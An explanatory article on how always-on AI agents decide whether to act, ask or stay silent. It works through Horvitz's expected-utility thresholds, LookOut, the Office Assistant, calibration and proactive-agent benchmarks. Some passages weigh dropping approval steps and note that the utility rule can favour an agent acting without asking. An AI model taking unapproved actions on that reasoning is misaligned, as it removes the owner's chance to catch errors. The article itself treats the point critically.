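# When an always-on AI agent should act, ask or wait without being told

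## How an always-on agent works and what it has to decide

An always-on agent is an AI agent that keeps its state between sessions and starts work when an event arrives or a timer runs out, without a new request from its user. Suppose its owner bought a television three weeks ago and is now in bed. At two in the morning, the shop emails an advertisement for the same set at $300 less. Without being asked, the agent finds the receipt elsewhere in the mailbox and looks up the shop's price-match policy, which lets the buyer claim the difference for a few more days. The agent could now send the refund request, draft it and leave it for the morning, message the owner to ask whether they kept the television, or drop the matter. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced wider access to the company's always-on agents, called dots, on 2 December 2026, describes almost the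 same errand. In that example, the refund request starts only "once you approve".

Software designers have argued since the 1990s about how an agent should choose between these courses. For most of that time the question had little practical importance, because few programs could have carried out the refund errand.

### The cycle of waking and sleeping

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for software developers published on 13 November, describes a cycle in which the agent is asleep most of the time. It is called "always-on" because that is how it seems to the user. When an event wakes the agent, a session opens, which is a transcript of messages and of the agent's calls to outside tools. The language model then works through the task in the same loop that other agents use, and the run ends with a record of what happened. The agent then sleeps until the next event, using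 no tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models.

When a run ends, the agent keeps only what the run stored. Cloudflare hosts such programs, and its documentation, *Long-running agents*, lists saved data and schedules among the things that survive a shutdown, and variables held in working memory among those that do not. So the agent that wakes at two o'clock knows about the television, or the owner's irritation at last week's message, only if an earlier run saved the fact or the agent can look it up.

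Anthropic divides the machinery around the model into five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. The event inbox collects anything that might be a reason to wake the agent, such as a new email, a scheduled job or a notice from another program. If each source called the agent directly, the design would be simpler, but two events arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. The owner of the television might end up with two refund requests or none. To prevent this, Anthropic uses a durable list of events, usually a database table, with one small program that writes to it and another that reads from it. The list also tracks each event's status, and the software can discard duplicates.

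Timers wake the agent when nothing has happened outside, for example to check the bills each week or to resume at eight o'clock a task it postponed at two. Memory carries facts and unfinished tasks from one run to the next. Permissions determine which accounts and tools the agent may use and which uses need a person's consent. The outbox delivers the agent's work to the owner, and choosing what goes into it is important when the agent wakes many times a day. Amazon Web Services (AWS) built an open-source program, Pizza Bot, largely around this problem. According to AWS's *Introducing Pizza Bot, an open source inbox for AI agents*, the agent comes back to the user when it has finished or is stuck, "and not before".

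Anthropic gives two reasons why agents of this kind have returned to favour. The first is lower cost, which matters for an agent that often runs and finds nothing worth doing. On a benchmark of long coding tasks, solving a task with the company's Opus 5.5 model was 78% cheaper than with Opus 5, and the saving on typical workloads was 40%. The second is better judgment. Anthropic writes that the latest models understand users' intentions more reliably and are better at choosing when to check in. It gives no figure to support this claim about its own product, and the case for letting an agent choose for itself depends mainly on whether the claim is true.

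### Starting something nobody asked for

A chatbot waits for a message. A rent reminder goes off on the first of the month without any message, but only because a person chose the day and the wording beforehand. Neither program has to decide whether to begin. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of research on agents that take the initiative, define a proactive intervention by comparing what the system does with the instruction it is working under, whether that is a request or a rule that the user set up earlier. An action counts as a proactive intervention if it meets four conditions:

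- The system itself introduces something that the instruction did not entail: an opportunity to help, a time to start, a subgoal, a step to gather information, or a commitment to act on the outside world.
- The system could have done otherwise, for instance by staying silent or by simply completing the task it had.
- It chose the action from its beliefs about the user's objective, the situation and the consequences.
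- Its objective includes a benefit that the user endorses, or a benefit to a task that they share.

The refund errand meets every condition. If the owner had said last month, "claim every price match you find", the same refund request would just be following instructions. Choosing the wording of a letter that the owner ordered does not qualify either. Tang and colleagues also distinguish initiative from autonomy. An agent that works alone for a day on a program its user ordered has a great deal of autonomy but may show no initiative. Offering a one-line suggestion that nobody requested is initiative, though it involves hardly any autonomy.

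The definition gets harder to apply as instructions get looser. *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by August 2026 paying ChatGPT users could set a prompt to run whenever something happened in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. In that case, a person has fixed the trigger. ChatGPT's scheduled research tasks send an alert only when something has changed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*, so the software has to judge what counts as a change. A standing assignment leaves even more open. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a dot told to watch an internet bill. The dot could flag a price rise and look for a better deal. Flagging the rise surely follows from the instruction, but two reasonable owners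 could disagree about whether the instruction also entails looking for another provider, and the definition doesn't explain how to decide.

Each time the agent wakes, it picks one of four modes. The names and descriptions below follow Tang and colleagues. The last column applies each mode to the television.

| Mode | What the agent does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing that the user can see, though it may go on observing | Leaves the matter alone for now |
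| Ask | Seeks a goal, a piece of evidence, a preference or permission | Asks whether the owner kept the set |
| Assist | Offers information, a suggestion or a draft that the user can reject | Leaves a drafted refund request |
| Act | Uses tools, commits resources or changes something outside | Submits the refund request |

The table includes silence because there is nothing to help with at most moments, and because staying silent keeps the other modes available. An agent that sends nothing at two o'clock can still send a message at eight, using whatever it has learned in between.

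The mode is only one part of the choice. Tang and colleagues write an action as a triple, (*m*, *z*, *ℓ*), where *m* is the mode, *z* the content (which question, which draft) and *ℓ* the delivery, including the channel. The same question can arrive as a phone alert in the middle of the night or as a line in the breakfast summary, and the alert is much more disruptive.

The agent also can't observe much of what it needs to know. Tang and colleagues split the unknowns into the state of the task and its surroundings, the user's goals and preferences, how real and urgent the need is, how interruptible the user currently is, and the long-term outcomes that the user would endorse. The agent can read the receipt and the sale price, but it can only estimate how likely it is that the owner thinks $300 is worth dealing with the shop, or that the television has since gone to a sister. The system records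 actual permission separately from these estimates, and changes that record only when it has verified that the user granted, altered or withdrew permission. An owner who accepted the last five refund drafts would probably let the agent send the sixth unread, but the agent doesn't yet have permission to do so.

### From a dispute of the 1990s to products

Researchers were already debating in the 1990s whether software should act without being told. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, argued that people had more mail, news and appointments than they could manage, and that software agents should learn their habits and take over some of the work. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended direct manipulation, a style of interface in which a person sees files and tools on a screen and handles them by pointing and dragging. He argued mainly that it is predictable.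 Each change follows from something the user did, so the user can foresee it and is responsible for it. When an agent acts on guesses, the user is less able to foresee the changes and less responsible for them.

Introducing the three essays in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, Marti Hearst described debates of this sort as a contest between total automation and user control. She proposed a middle way, the mixed-initiative system, in which either the person or the machine may start the next step and each does what it is best at when the moment is right. Her example was AIDE, a program that helped people explore data in a statistics package by both making suggestions and taking direction. The proposal leaves open the hard part, which is judging when the moment is right. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who wrote one of the essays, treated that judgment as a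 problem of uncertainty, and later researchers started from his decision rule.

Commercial assistants began to face the problem in earnest with ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI released in 2025. VentureBeat reported that Pulse went through a subscriber's chats, stored memory and feedback each night, researched what seemed relevant and delivered updates the next day. Access to mail and calendar was off by default. OpenAI's Fidji Simo made a case for it much like Maes's, observing that the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. On 17 June 2026, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026), OpenAI gave subscribers 14 more days with Pulse and moved its summaries to scheduled tasks, a step back towards preset reminders. In October, *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (Dimache, 2026) listed Google's Gemini Spark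 and Meta's Muse among the always-on agents that were new or substantially changed that year. Dimache says these agents work inside users' accounts on schedules or triggers, without a fresh prompt, and that some can spend money. OpenAI unveiled its own always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. Between conversations, a dot uses read-only tools to look through its owner's connected apps for ways to help. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, relays OpenAI's account of an early tester whose dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it once he had approved. A personal dot at first required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. Since 2 December, dots have been available worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan as well as on Pro and two Business plans, and they are on by default for Enterprise customers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with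 Meta Muse*, treated that expansion as a move against Meta's agent.

### Approval steps, and why a background agent may have none

An approval step pauses an agent until a person says yes to a particular action. In the television example, the agent would pause after drafting the refund request and before sending it. Someone already talking to a chatbot can answer in seconds, but an agent working overnight may stop at its first request for approval and wait until morning. OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* warns that an action requiring approval may pause a task, and advises users to check for a pending approval if a task has stopped responding.

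Developers can avoid some of these pauses by collecting permission in advance. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always ask" setting, which makes ChatGPT ask before it reads or changes anything in an app, and an "Allow read actions" setting, which lets it read without asking. Something like the second setting is nearly essential for an always-on agent. If the owner had needed to approve every check of the mailbox, the agent would never have found out about the television.

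For actions that do change something, the argument for dropping the approval step is that people hardly ever refuse. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece from a software company, relays Anthropic's finding that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic has since made an automatic mode the default there. The high rate does not by itself show that people had stopped reading the prompts, since nearly all the requests may have been sound. It does mean that the prompts seldom changed what happened, though each one interrupted the work. Asking still gives people a chance to catch the remaining errors before they take effect. That chance matters more for an angry letter to a landlord, which nobody can recall once the landlord has read it, than for a mistaken refund request, which the shop can cancel in the morning.

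## The expected-utility rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent should be surer of its owner's wishes before it sends an angry letter than before it sends a refund request. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 conference paper by Eric Horvitz, gives a way to calculate how much surer. Under its rule, a program should act only when acting has a higher expected utility for the user than doing nothing. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up.

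The mathematics is elementary decision theory, which Horvitz applied to faults he saw in the software agents of the time. Those agents guessed badly at what people wanted, took too little account of the consequences of a wrong guess, acted at bad times, and gave people few ways to guide or correct them.

### LookOut and its three responses

Horvitz's test system, LookOut, ran on top of Microsoft Outlook, a mail and calendar program. Without LookOut, someone who read an email proposing lunch on Thursday normally had to open the calendar, find the day, and enter the time and subject. LookOut searched the open message for a date and time, then filled in a draft appointment that the user could correct and save. It interpreted relative dates from the day the message was written, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. If it couldn't find a definite time, it opened the calendar to the most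 likely day, week or month and left the rest to the user. This followed one of Horvitz's design principles, that a program that is unsure should do less but do it correctly.

Before any of this, LookOut had to judge whether the person wanted an appointment at all. A text classifier, a program that sorts messages by their wording, supplied the probability. Horvitz initially trained it on about 1,000 messages, 500 relevant to scheduling and 500 irrelevant. Given the probability and the likely costs and benefits, LookOut did one of three things:

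- It did nothing and left the user to carry on in Outlook.
- It asked whether the user wanted to see the calendar or schedule an appointment.
- It went ahead and prepared the calendar view or the appointment.

Even the boldest of these was close to what Tang and colleagues call assisting, since the user still had to save the appointment. A mistake wasted a few seconds and took up some space on the screen. Horvitz therefore developed the rule in a setting where mistakes did little harm, which matters when the same arithmetic is used to decide whether an agent sends an invoice to a client.

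He also designed LookOut to make its errors less disruptive. In one setting, an animated character asked LookOut's question aloud and listened for the answer. If the user was too busy to reply, the character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when the classifier gave a higher probability that the user wanted help, and longer still if it heard a "hmmm". If the user said "no" or "go away", it nodded and left immediately. Users could instead run LookOut by hand, and could have its icon show a red check mark whenever the program would otherwise have stepped in.

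### Deriving the action threshold

At any moment the user either has the goal in question, such as scheduling a meeting, or does not. In each case the program either acts or refrains. Horvitz assigned each of the four outcomes a utility, *u*, on a scale from zero to one:

- *u*(act, goal): the program helps, and the user wanted help.
- *u*(act, no goal): the program helps when the user wanted nothing, which is a false alarm.
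- *u*(no act, goal): the program stays out of the way, and the user misses help they wanted.
- *u*(no act, no goal): the program stays out of the way, as the user would wish.

Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal, given what the program has observed. The two expected utilities are then:

EU(act) = *p* × *u*(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, no goal)

EU(no act) = *p* × *u*(no act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(no act, no goal)

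Each is a straight line when plotted against *p*. At *p* = 0 doing nothing is normally better, at *p* = 1 acting is, and somewhere between them the lines cross. The crossing point is the action threshold, *p*\*. To find it, set the two expressions equal and collect the terms in *p* on one side and those in 1 − *p* on the other:

*p* × [*u*(act, goal) − *u*(no act, goal)] = (1 − *p*) × [*u*(no act, no goal) − *u*(act, no goal)]

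Solving for *p* gives:

*p*\* = [*u*(no act, no goal) − *u*(act, no goal)] / {[*u*(no act, no goal) − *u*(act, no goal)] + [*u*(act, goal) − *u*(no act, goal)]}

The threshold for acting depends on the harm of a false alarm and the benefit of wanted help. The harm is how much worse off the user is when the program acts unwanted than when it does nothing. The threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit, so only their ratio matters. If the two are equal, the program should act when the probability that the user wants help is above 50%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%.

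Horvitz let these values vary with the situation. When a user is absorbed in another task, an unwanted appointment window does more harm, so the threshold rises. A larger screen lowers it, because the window covers less of what the person was looking at. The threshold also falls when the user is in a hurry, because missing help they wanted then does more harm. LookOut's quick, apologetic exits lower the threshold too, by making a false alarm less annoying, which justifies offering help at a lower probability.

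### Adding a question, and the case of the forgotten invoice

Asking the user adds a third line to the graph. If the user wants help, asking is usually a little worse than helping, because the user has to read and answer the question. If the user doesn't want help, asking is usually much better than acting, because the program can still stop. The line for asking therefore tends to start above the line for acting and finish below it. Where it rises above both other lines, it creates two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

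Reynar's account of an invoice that OpenAI's early tester forgot to send to a publication provides a numerical example, using illustrative utilities. Suppose the agent has the invoice ready and must choose whether to send it, ask the owner or do nothing. The owner might not want it sent, having already billed the publication from another account or agreed to write the piece for free.

| Choice | Invoice wanted | Invoice not wanted |
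|---|---|---|
| Send it | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The values for asking already include what follows from the answer. When the invoice is wanted, the owner says yes and the money arrives, less 0.15 for the delay and the trouble of replying. When it is not wanted, the question wastes some of the owner's attention and leaves them 0.2 worse off than silence would have. The three expected utilities are:

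EU(send) = *p*

EU(ask) = 0.85*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 + 0.15*p*

EU(nothing) = 0.2*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) = 0.9 − 0.7*p*

Asking and doing nothing have equal expected utility when 0.7 + 0.15*p* = 0.9 − 0.7*p*, which gives *p* = 0.2/0.85, or about 0.235. Sending and asking have equal expected utility when *p* = 0.7 + 0.15*p*, which gives *p* = 0.7/0.85, or about 0.824. So the agent should do nothing if it thinks the chance that the owner wants the invoice sent is below 23.5%, ask if it is between 23.5% and 82.4%, and send the invoice without asking if it is higher.

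Now suppose the publication is the owner's best client, and a demand for money it doesn't owe might end the relationship. The value of sending an unwanted invoice then falls from 0 to, say, −5. This is outside Horvitz's zero-to-one scale, but adding 5 to every utility and dividing by 6 brings them all back within it without changing the thresholds. The expected utility of sending becomes 6*p* − 5, which exceeds that of asking when *p* is above 5.7/5.85, or about 0.974. The lower threshold, between doing nothing and asking, stays at 0.235 because neither can produce a wrong invoice.

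| Probability that the invoice is wanted | Do nothing | Ask | Send, if a wrong invoice is worth 0 | Send, if a wrong invoice is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.715 | 0.10 | −4.40 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.835 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 98% | 0.214 | 0.847 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

At 90%, the agent should send the invoice under the original values but ask when a valued client is at stake. A single cutoff for every kind of action would get one of those cases wrong.

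A question can be so disruptive that asking is never the best choice. If asking became 0.25 worse whatever the answer, perhaps because the owner was asleep, the line for asking would drop to the point where the other two cross, at about 53%. If it were any worse than that, the agent would go directly from staying silent to sending as the probability rose. This result is uncomfortable because the rule can favour acting without asking when a question would be very disruptive. With the valued client, asking would still be best over some range of probabilities even if it were 0.25 worse, because the mistakes it prevents are so much larger.

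The tester's dot asked, which was the right choice under the rule if a wrong invoice would have done a lot of harm or if the dot wasn't very sure. But a flat requirement to get approval for outgoing invoices would also have made it ask, without weighing any probabilities.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Before the rule, Horvitz's group did work that led to one of the best-known failures in software that offers help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) describes how Microsoft Research began the project in 1993 and showed the Office division a prototype for the Excel spreadsheet in January 1994. A descendant shipped three years later as the Office Assistant in Office 97.

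The prototype covered roughly 40 problems that an Excel user might have. It used a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, so that evidence about one variable changes the estimates for others. The evidence included the user's recent actions, the state of the spreadsheet, their experience with the software and any words they typed into a help box. The model used this evidence to estimate how likely the user was to have each problem and, separately, how likely they were to welcome help at that moment. The second estimate rose, for instance, when a user searched through several menus, selected the whole sheet and then paused.

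When that figure passed a threshold that the user had chosen, a small window appeared with suggestions and a "volume control" for changing the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and closed, and it stayed closed until the system's best guesses about the user's needs had changed. The researchers also experimented with setting the threshold by weighing drawbacks against benefits, as Horvitz later did in LookOut.

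An earlier study gave good evidence that false alarms could do harm. Excel users worked through set tasks while human experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system. Even the experts, who did not know what the tasks were, were typically unsure what a user was trying to do. When they guessed wrong, users often took the advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts then read this activity as a sign that they had guessed right, and sent more of the same advice. A bad suggestion therefore took up more than the few seconds needed to dismiss it, and it also made the user's later behavior a less reliable guide to what the user wanted. With practice the experts became more cautious, broke their advice into small steps and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x").

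The shipped Office Assistant left out much of the prototype's design. It covered many more user goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each Office program, but in less depth. It had no lasting profile of the user and did not reason about their skill. It considered only a few recent, simple actions, and when the user typed a question, it ignored what they had just been doing. Most importantly, it lacked the part that decided whether to offer help unasked. Horvitz and colleagues write that users could see the results of its inference only when they explicitly asked for help. An abstract for *The Lumiere Project* (1998) on Horvitz's website describes the prototypes as the basis for "components of" the Assistant, a narrower claim than the full paper's.

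Many users found the Office Assistant irritating. Its default character was a cartoon paperclip, soon known as Clippy, and people remember it mainly for interrupting them to say they seemed to be writing a letter. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP, released in 2001, and dropped it from Office 2007. If the researchers' account of the product is right, interruptions like the one about the letter cannot have come from Lumière's calculation of whether the user wanted help.

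Clippy is therefore poor evidence against the expected-utility rule, and it isn't evidence for the rule either. The omitted threshold might have made the Assistant tolerable, but the experts' difficulties suggest that a program watching the same screen would still often have guessed wrong. The evidence from LookOut is also inconclusive. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) reports how long several users looked at a message before turning to the calendar, but not whether people got more done with LookOut than without it.

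### Where the utilities come from, and whose they are

An obvious objection to the invoice example is that its numbers are made up. LookOut's designers also had to choose numbers for the program's default utilities. Users could replace these with their own or set the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz answered the complaint by observing that any threshold a person picks by hand implies a set of expected utilities, even if the program never calculates them. Someone who tells an agent to act only when it is 90% sure is in effect treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as wanted help is good. A company whose agent sends a notification for every event is assuming that notifications do no harm. The logic is sound, and it answers the charge that only this rule needs invented numbers, but the numbers may still be inaccurate.

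Small disagreements about these values can have large effects. Suppose two owners agree with everything in the invoice table except the value of a needless question, which one puts at 0.8 and the other at 0.6. The first would want the agent to ask once the probability passed about 13%, and the second only above about 32%. An agent with one set of defaults will ask the second owner too often or the first too rarely. *Who's Asking For Help?* (Hui and Boutilier, 2006) identified an obstacle to automatic help: uncertainty about both what a particular person needs and how that person likes to interact with the software.

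An agent could try to learn each owner's values from their reactions, though Tang and colleagues describe a gap in that evidence. The agent sees a rejection after a poor suggestion, but after staying silent it cannot see whether the person needed help, so two of Horvitz's four outcomes look identical to it. An agent that learns only to win acceptances will favour moments when people readily say yes, and may overlook other people it could have helped.

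Tang and colleagues also propose a fuller utility formula. It adds the immediate benefit to the task and any long-term benefit that the user endorses, then subtracts terms for interruption, questioning, mistaken actions and lost privacy. Every term after the first has a weight, and researchers should either fix the weights before a study or report the terms separately. Tang and colleagues leave out trust, engagement and acceptance, which they treat as observations that need interpreting, and they warn against maximising these automatically. This is a sensible precaution, because the company that sells an agent usually sets its defaults and may profit from messages the owner doesn't need.

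OpenAI gives owners some say over these choices, through words and settings instead of numbers. According to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), people give their dots goals, define what the dots can do on their own, and can set preferences through Custom Rules. If an owner writes "never send an invoice without showing me", no probability that the owner would approve is high enough to justify sending one unseen. An instruction like "Don't bother me with small things" leaves the agent to work out what counts as small, and so to supply most of the utilities itself.

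Even perfect knowledge of the owner's values may not be enough, because the agent's actions also affect other people. Reynar, whose company sells software for teams, imagines an office manager who receives an email from a supplier saying that the annual plan will renew on 1 November instead of 1 December. The manager's dot may well flag the email to the manager. But the operations lead, who had planned to cut licences before December, most needs to know, and the finance lead has the payment in December's budget. If the dot counts only what the news is worth to its owner, it might reasonably stay silent while two colleagues lose money. The designer can add the colleagues' losses to the utilities, since nothing in the equations restricts them to one person's interests, but somebody then has to decide how much the colleagues count, and the equations don't determine that.

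### Why a fixed threshold on need can be wrong

A more technical objection applies even if everyone agrees on the utilities. Suppose a developer works out the invoice thresholds once, builds them in, and then has the agent estimate only the probability that the owner needs an invoice sent. Proposition 1 in Tang and colleagues' paper gives the conditions under which this shortcut is safe.

They allow any finite number of candidate actions, which the developer has arranged in advance by how intrusive or risky they are. Everything else about the situation stays fixed, including the agent's permissions. The utility of candidate *i* is then a straight line in *p*:

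*U*ᵢ(*p*) = *u*ᵢ₀ + *p* × *d*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ₀ is the candidate's value when nobody needs help, and *d*ᵢ is how much that value changes when somebody does. At each probability the agent should choose whichever line is highest. The best choice can change only where two lines cross, at

*p*ᵢⱼ = (*u*ᵢ₀ − *u*ⱼ₀) / (*d*ⱼ − *d*ᵢ)

and only if no third line is higher at that point. If the slopes never decrease from the least intrusive candidate to the most, a rising probability can move the agent only towards more intrusive actions, never back again. The invoice example satisfies this condition. Its slopes are −0.7 for doing nothing, 0.15 for asking and 1.0 for sending, and putting the first two lines into the formula gives (0.9 − 0.7)/(0.15 + 0.7), the same 0.235 as before. Tang and colleagues cite Horvitz's analysis as one instance of their result.

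The proposition holds other conditions fixed, such as the quality of the help, and an agent that checks only the probability of need may miss changes in them. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the owner wants to bill the publication, but the emails disagree about the fee and the agent has probably put the wrong amount on the invoice. Sending this invoice might be worth only 0.3 even if the owner does want to send one. Asking would then be worth more than sending at any probability of need, even 100%, but an agent using the built-in threshold of 82.4% would still send the invoice.

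The owner can also be more likely to need help when interruptions are more disruptive. Suppose that in a quiet week there is a 30% chance that the owner has forgotten an invoice and wants it sent. With the original utilities, asking has an expected utility of 0.745 and doing nothing 0.69, so the agent should ask. The next week, the owner is working to a deadline. They are more likely to have forgotten, so the probability rises to 50%, but a question would break their concentration, which lowers the utility of asking by 0.3. The expected utilities are now 0.475 for asking, 0.5 for sending the invoice and 0.55 for doing nothing. The agent should therefore do nothing, at least until the deadline has passed, even though the need is more likely. No fixed threshold on the probability of need would give the right answer in both weeks.

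In fairness, Horvitz anticipated much of this. His thresholds were meant to change with the user's attention, the screen and time pressure, and an agent that recalculates them each week would handle the deadline correctly. The objection is stronger against Lumière's volume control and LookOut's option of setting two thresholds directly, since both compare a probability of need with a number that stays fixed until the user changes it. Such controls are practical because they are easy to understand and need no model of the user's week. But they suit a program that does one kind of thing, as LookOut did, much better than an agent that may be sending an invoice at nine o'clock and moving a dental appointment at ten.

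Tang and colleagues depart from the older rule by removing any action that the owner has not authorised before they compare the options. They do not weigh a lack of permission against the benefits, because a large enough benefit can justify almost any action in an expected-utility calculation. They also remove actions that carry too high a chance of severe harm. An agent that is 99% sure about the invoice but has no permission to send it may still ask for that permission.

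For actions that remain on the list, the agent needs an accurate probability estimate when a mistake would do a lot of harm. In the valued-client example, it should send the invoice only if the probability that the invoice is wanted is above 97.4%. Suppose the agent is 98% sure and sends it, but only 93% of the invoices it is that sure about turn out to be wanted. Sending is then worth 0.58 on average, while asking would have been worth about 0.84. The agent applied the rule correctly but made the wrong choice because its estimate was five percentage points too high.

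## Estimating whether help is wanted

The expected-utility rule starts from the probability that the owner wants help, which an always-on agent has to estimate from indirect evidence, such as a finished article with no matching bill.

### From events to a probability

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines the estimation task in a way that other researchers have since built on. The agent receives the user's recent activity, such as typing or browsing; recent events on the computer, such as an email arriving; and the current state of files and open web pages. It then predicts a task the user might hand over, or predicts that there is none. To gather realistic examples, Lu and colleagues recorded people's computer use with monitoring software, merged the keystrokes and clicks into longer segments, and had a language model describe each segment. *ContextAgent* (2025) adds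 signals from wearable sensors to the agent's inputs.

The designer must also decide when the agent should make an estimate. Tang and colleagues list several ways to divide the stream of observations: at fixed intervals, whenever an event occurs, at each stage of a task, or in periods when the user would accept an interruption. A desktop demonstration by Lu and colleagues checks every 15 seconds by default, and each check requires a language model to process the recent history, even if the agent then stays silent. An agent that wakes only for new mail makes far fewer checks. But a forgotten invoice produces no email, so only a timer would prompt the agent to look for it.

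A language model can judge whether help is wanted at each decision point by either writing a suggestion or leaving the space blank, but this gives a yes or no instead of a probability. To get a probability, the developer can ask the model a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. A much smaller classifier can also make the estimate, calling the language model only when the user seems likely to want help.

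*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier of this kind. It represents a session as a graph, with each event a point linked to earlier events and to the files, programs, web pages and searches it involved. If the user keeps returning to one script, those events all link to the same point, whereas a written log would mention the script each time. The classifier passes information along the links three times, then gives the latest event a score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.5 or higher, it calls the language model and gives it a list of the files and topics that seem most relevant. Scoring an event took 11 milliseconds on a server. Two language models that answered yes or no took 40 and 79 milliseconds, and one that wrote a suggestion took almost four seconds.

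### Calibration

An agent's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often people want help. For example, the owner should want help on about 80% of the occasions when the agent's estimate is 80%. The threshold rule needs calibrated estimates because it compares them with a cutoff that comes from the utilities. Ranking the events correctly isn't enough. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 99% to every invoice that the owner wants sent and 90% to every invoice that they don't. It has separated the two groups perfectly, but every estimate is above the 82.4% cutoff in the original invoice example, so the agent would send them all.

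Researchers often report two measures, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the user wanted help and 0 if not. Expected calibration error sorts the estimates into bands, such as 70% to 80%, and averages the gap in each band between the estimates and the share of cases in which the user wanted help. Tang and colleagues warn against relying on expected calibration error alone, because the result depends on where the bands begin and end.

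Liu and colleagues' graph model did poorly on both. Its expected calibration error was 0.336, an average gap of about 34 percentage points. One likely reason is that 88% of its training examples called for help, compared with about 34% of the test events. The researchers then applied temperature scaling, which divided the log-odds of every estimate by about 3.27. This pulled the estimates towards 50%, so an estimate of 95% became 71%. The calibration error fell to 0.227 and the Brier score from 0.310 to 0.259. A program that always gave an estimate of 34% would still have had a better Brier score, about 0.224.

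The correction changed none of the classifier's decisions, since it never moves an estimate across the 50% cutoff. It would change the agent's decision in the invoice example, because the agent should send the invoice at 95% but ask at 71%.

### Why most interventions can be false alarms

Suppose an agent makes one decision a minute, or 1,440 a day, and its owner has a real need for help at five of them. The agent's detector catches 90% of the needs and wrongly reports a need in 1% of the other minutes. On an average day that gives 4.5 hits (5 × 0.9) and about 14 false alarms (1,435 × 0.01). The share of interventions that the owner wants is therefore:

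4.5 / (4.5 + 14.35) = 24%

The detector is rarely wrong in any given minute, but quiet minutes outnumber needs by 287 to one, so only 24% of its alarms are correct. With the invoice utilities, that is just above the 23.5% at which asking becomes better than doing nothing, and far below the 82.4% needed for sending. To reach that level, the detector would have to cut its false alarms to about one a day, or one in every 1,500 quiet minutes.

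The same detector looks very different when needs are more common:

| Setting | Decisions | Real needs | Hits | False alarms | Interventions wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute of the day | 1,440 | 5 | 4.5 | 14.35 | 24% |
| Each new email | 50 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 91% |
| A test in which 34% of events call for help | 100 | 34 | 30.6 | 0.66 | 98% |

The figure for email is probably too optimistic, because an email is harder to classify than a minute in which nothing happens, and the detector would likely err on more than 1% of emails. Still, the table shows why a good score on a test in which help is often needed is weak evidence of how often an agent will bother its owner at home.

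Accuracy is an even worse guide, because an agent that never intervened would be right in 99.7% of the minutes, while this detector is right in 99.0%. Tang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how often users need help in their data, along with the number of false interventions per hour.

### Unneeded suggestions on a computer desktop

Lu and colleagues built ProactiveBench, a test with 6,790 synthetic events for training and 233 events from real computer use for testing, covering coding, writing and daily life. At each event, a model proposes a task or stays silent, and a small language model judges its response. The researchers trained this judge to imitate human annotators, who had judged a separate set of proposals and could also mark an event as needing no task. The judge matched the annotators on about 92% of 120 test cases. But the annotators were reading activity logs,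 so their verdicts may differ from those of the person using the computer.

The models of 2024 offered help far too often. The judge rejected 52% of suggestions from GPT-4o and 65% from the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which offered help even when the user had only switched between programs. Training on the synthetic events brought Qwen2-7B, a small open model, to an F1 score of 66.5, compared with 64.6 for GPT-4o. F1 combines precision, the share of suggestions the judge accepts, with recall, the share of needs the model meets. The judge still rejected half of the trained model's suggestions.

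Two of the benchmark's terms are easy to misread. Its "false alarm" rate is the share of suggestions that the judge rejects, which would be 76% for the minute-by-minute detector, not 1%. Its written definition of recall also counts correct silences, although some published figures are too low to fit it.

By 2026 the best models had improved considerably. Liu and colleagues tested 14 models on the same 233 events, first alone and then with the graph model choosing the moments and supplying the relevant files and topics. Six of them show the range:

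| Model | Suggestions accepted, alone | Suggestions accepted, with graph model | F1, alone | F1, with graph model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.2% | 58.7% | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.1% | 57.3% | 26.1 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 59.4% | 47.1 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.9% | 62.6% | 58.6 | 76.2 |
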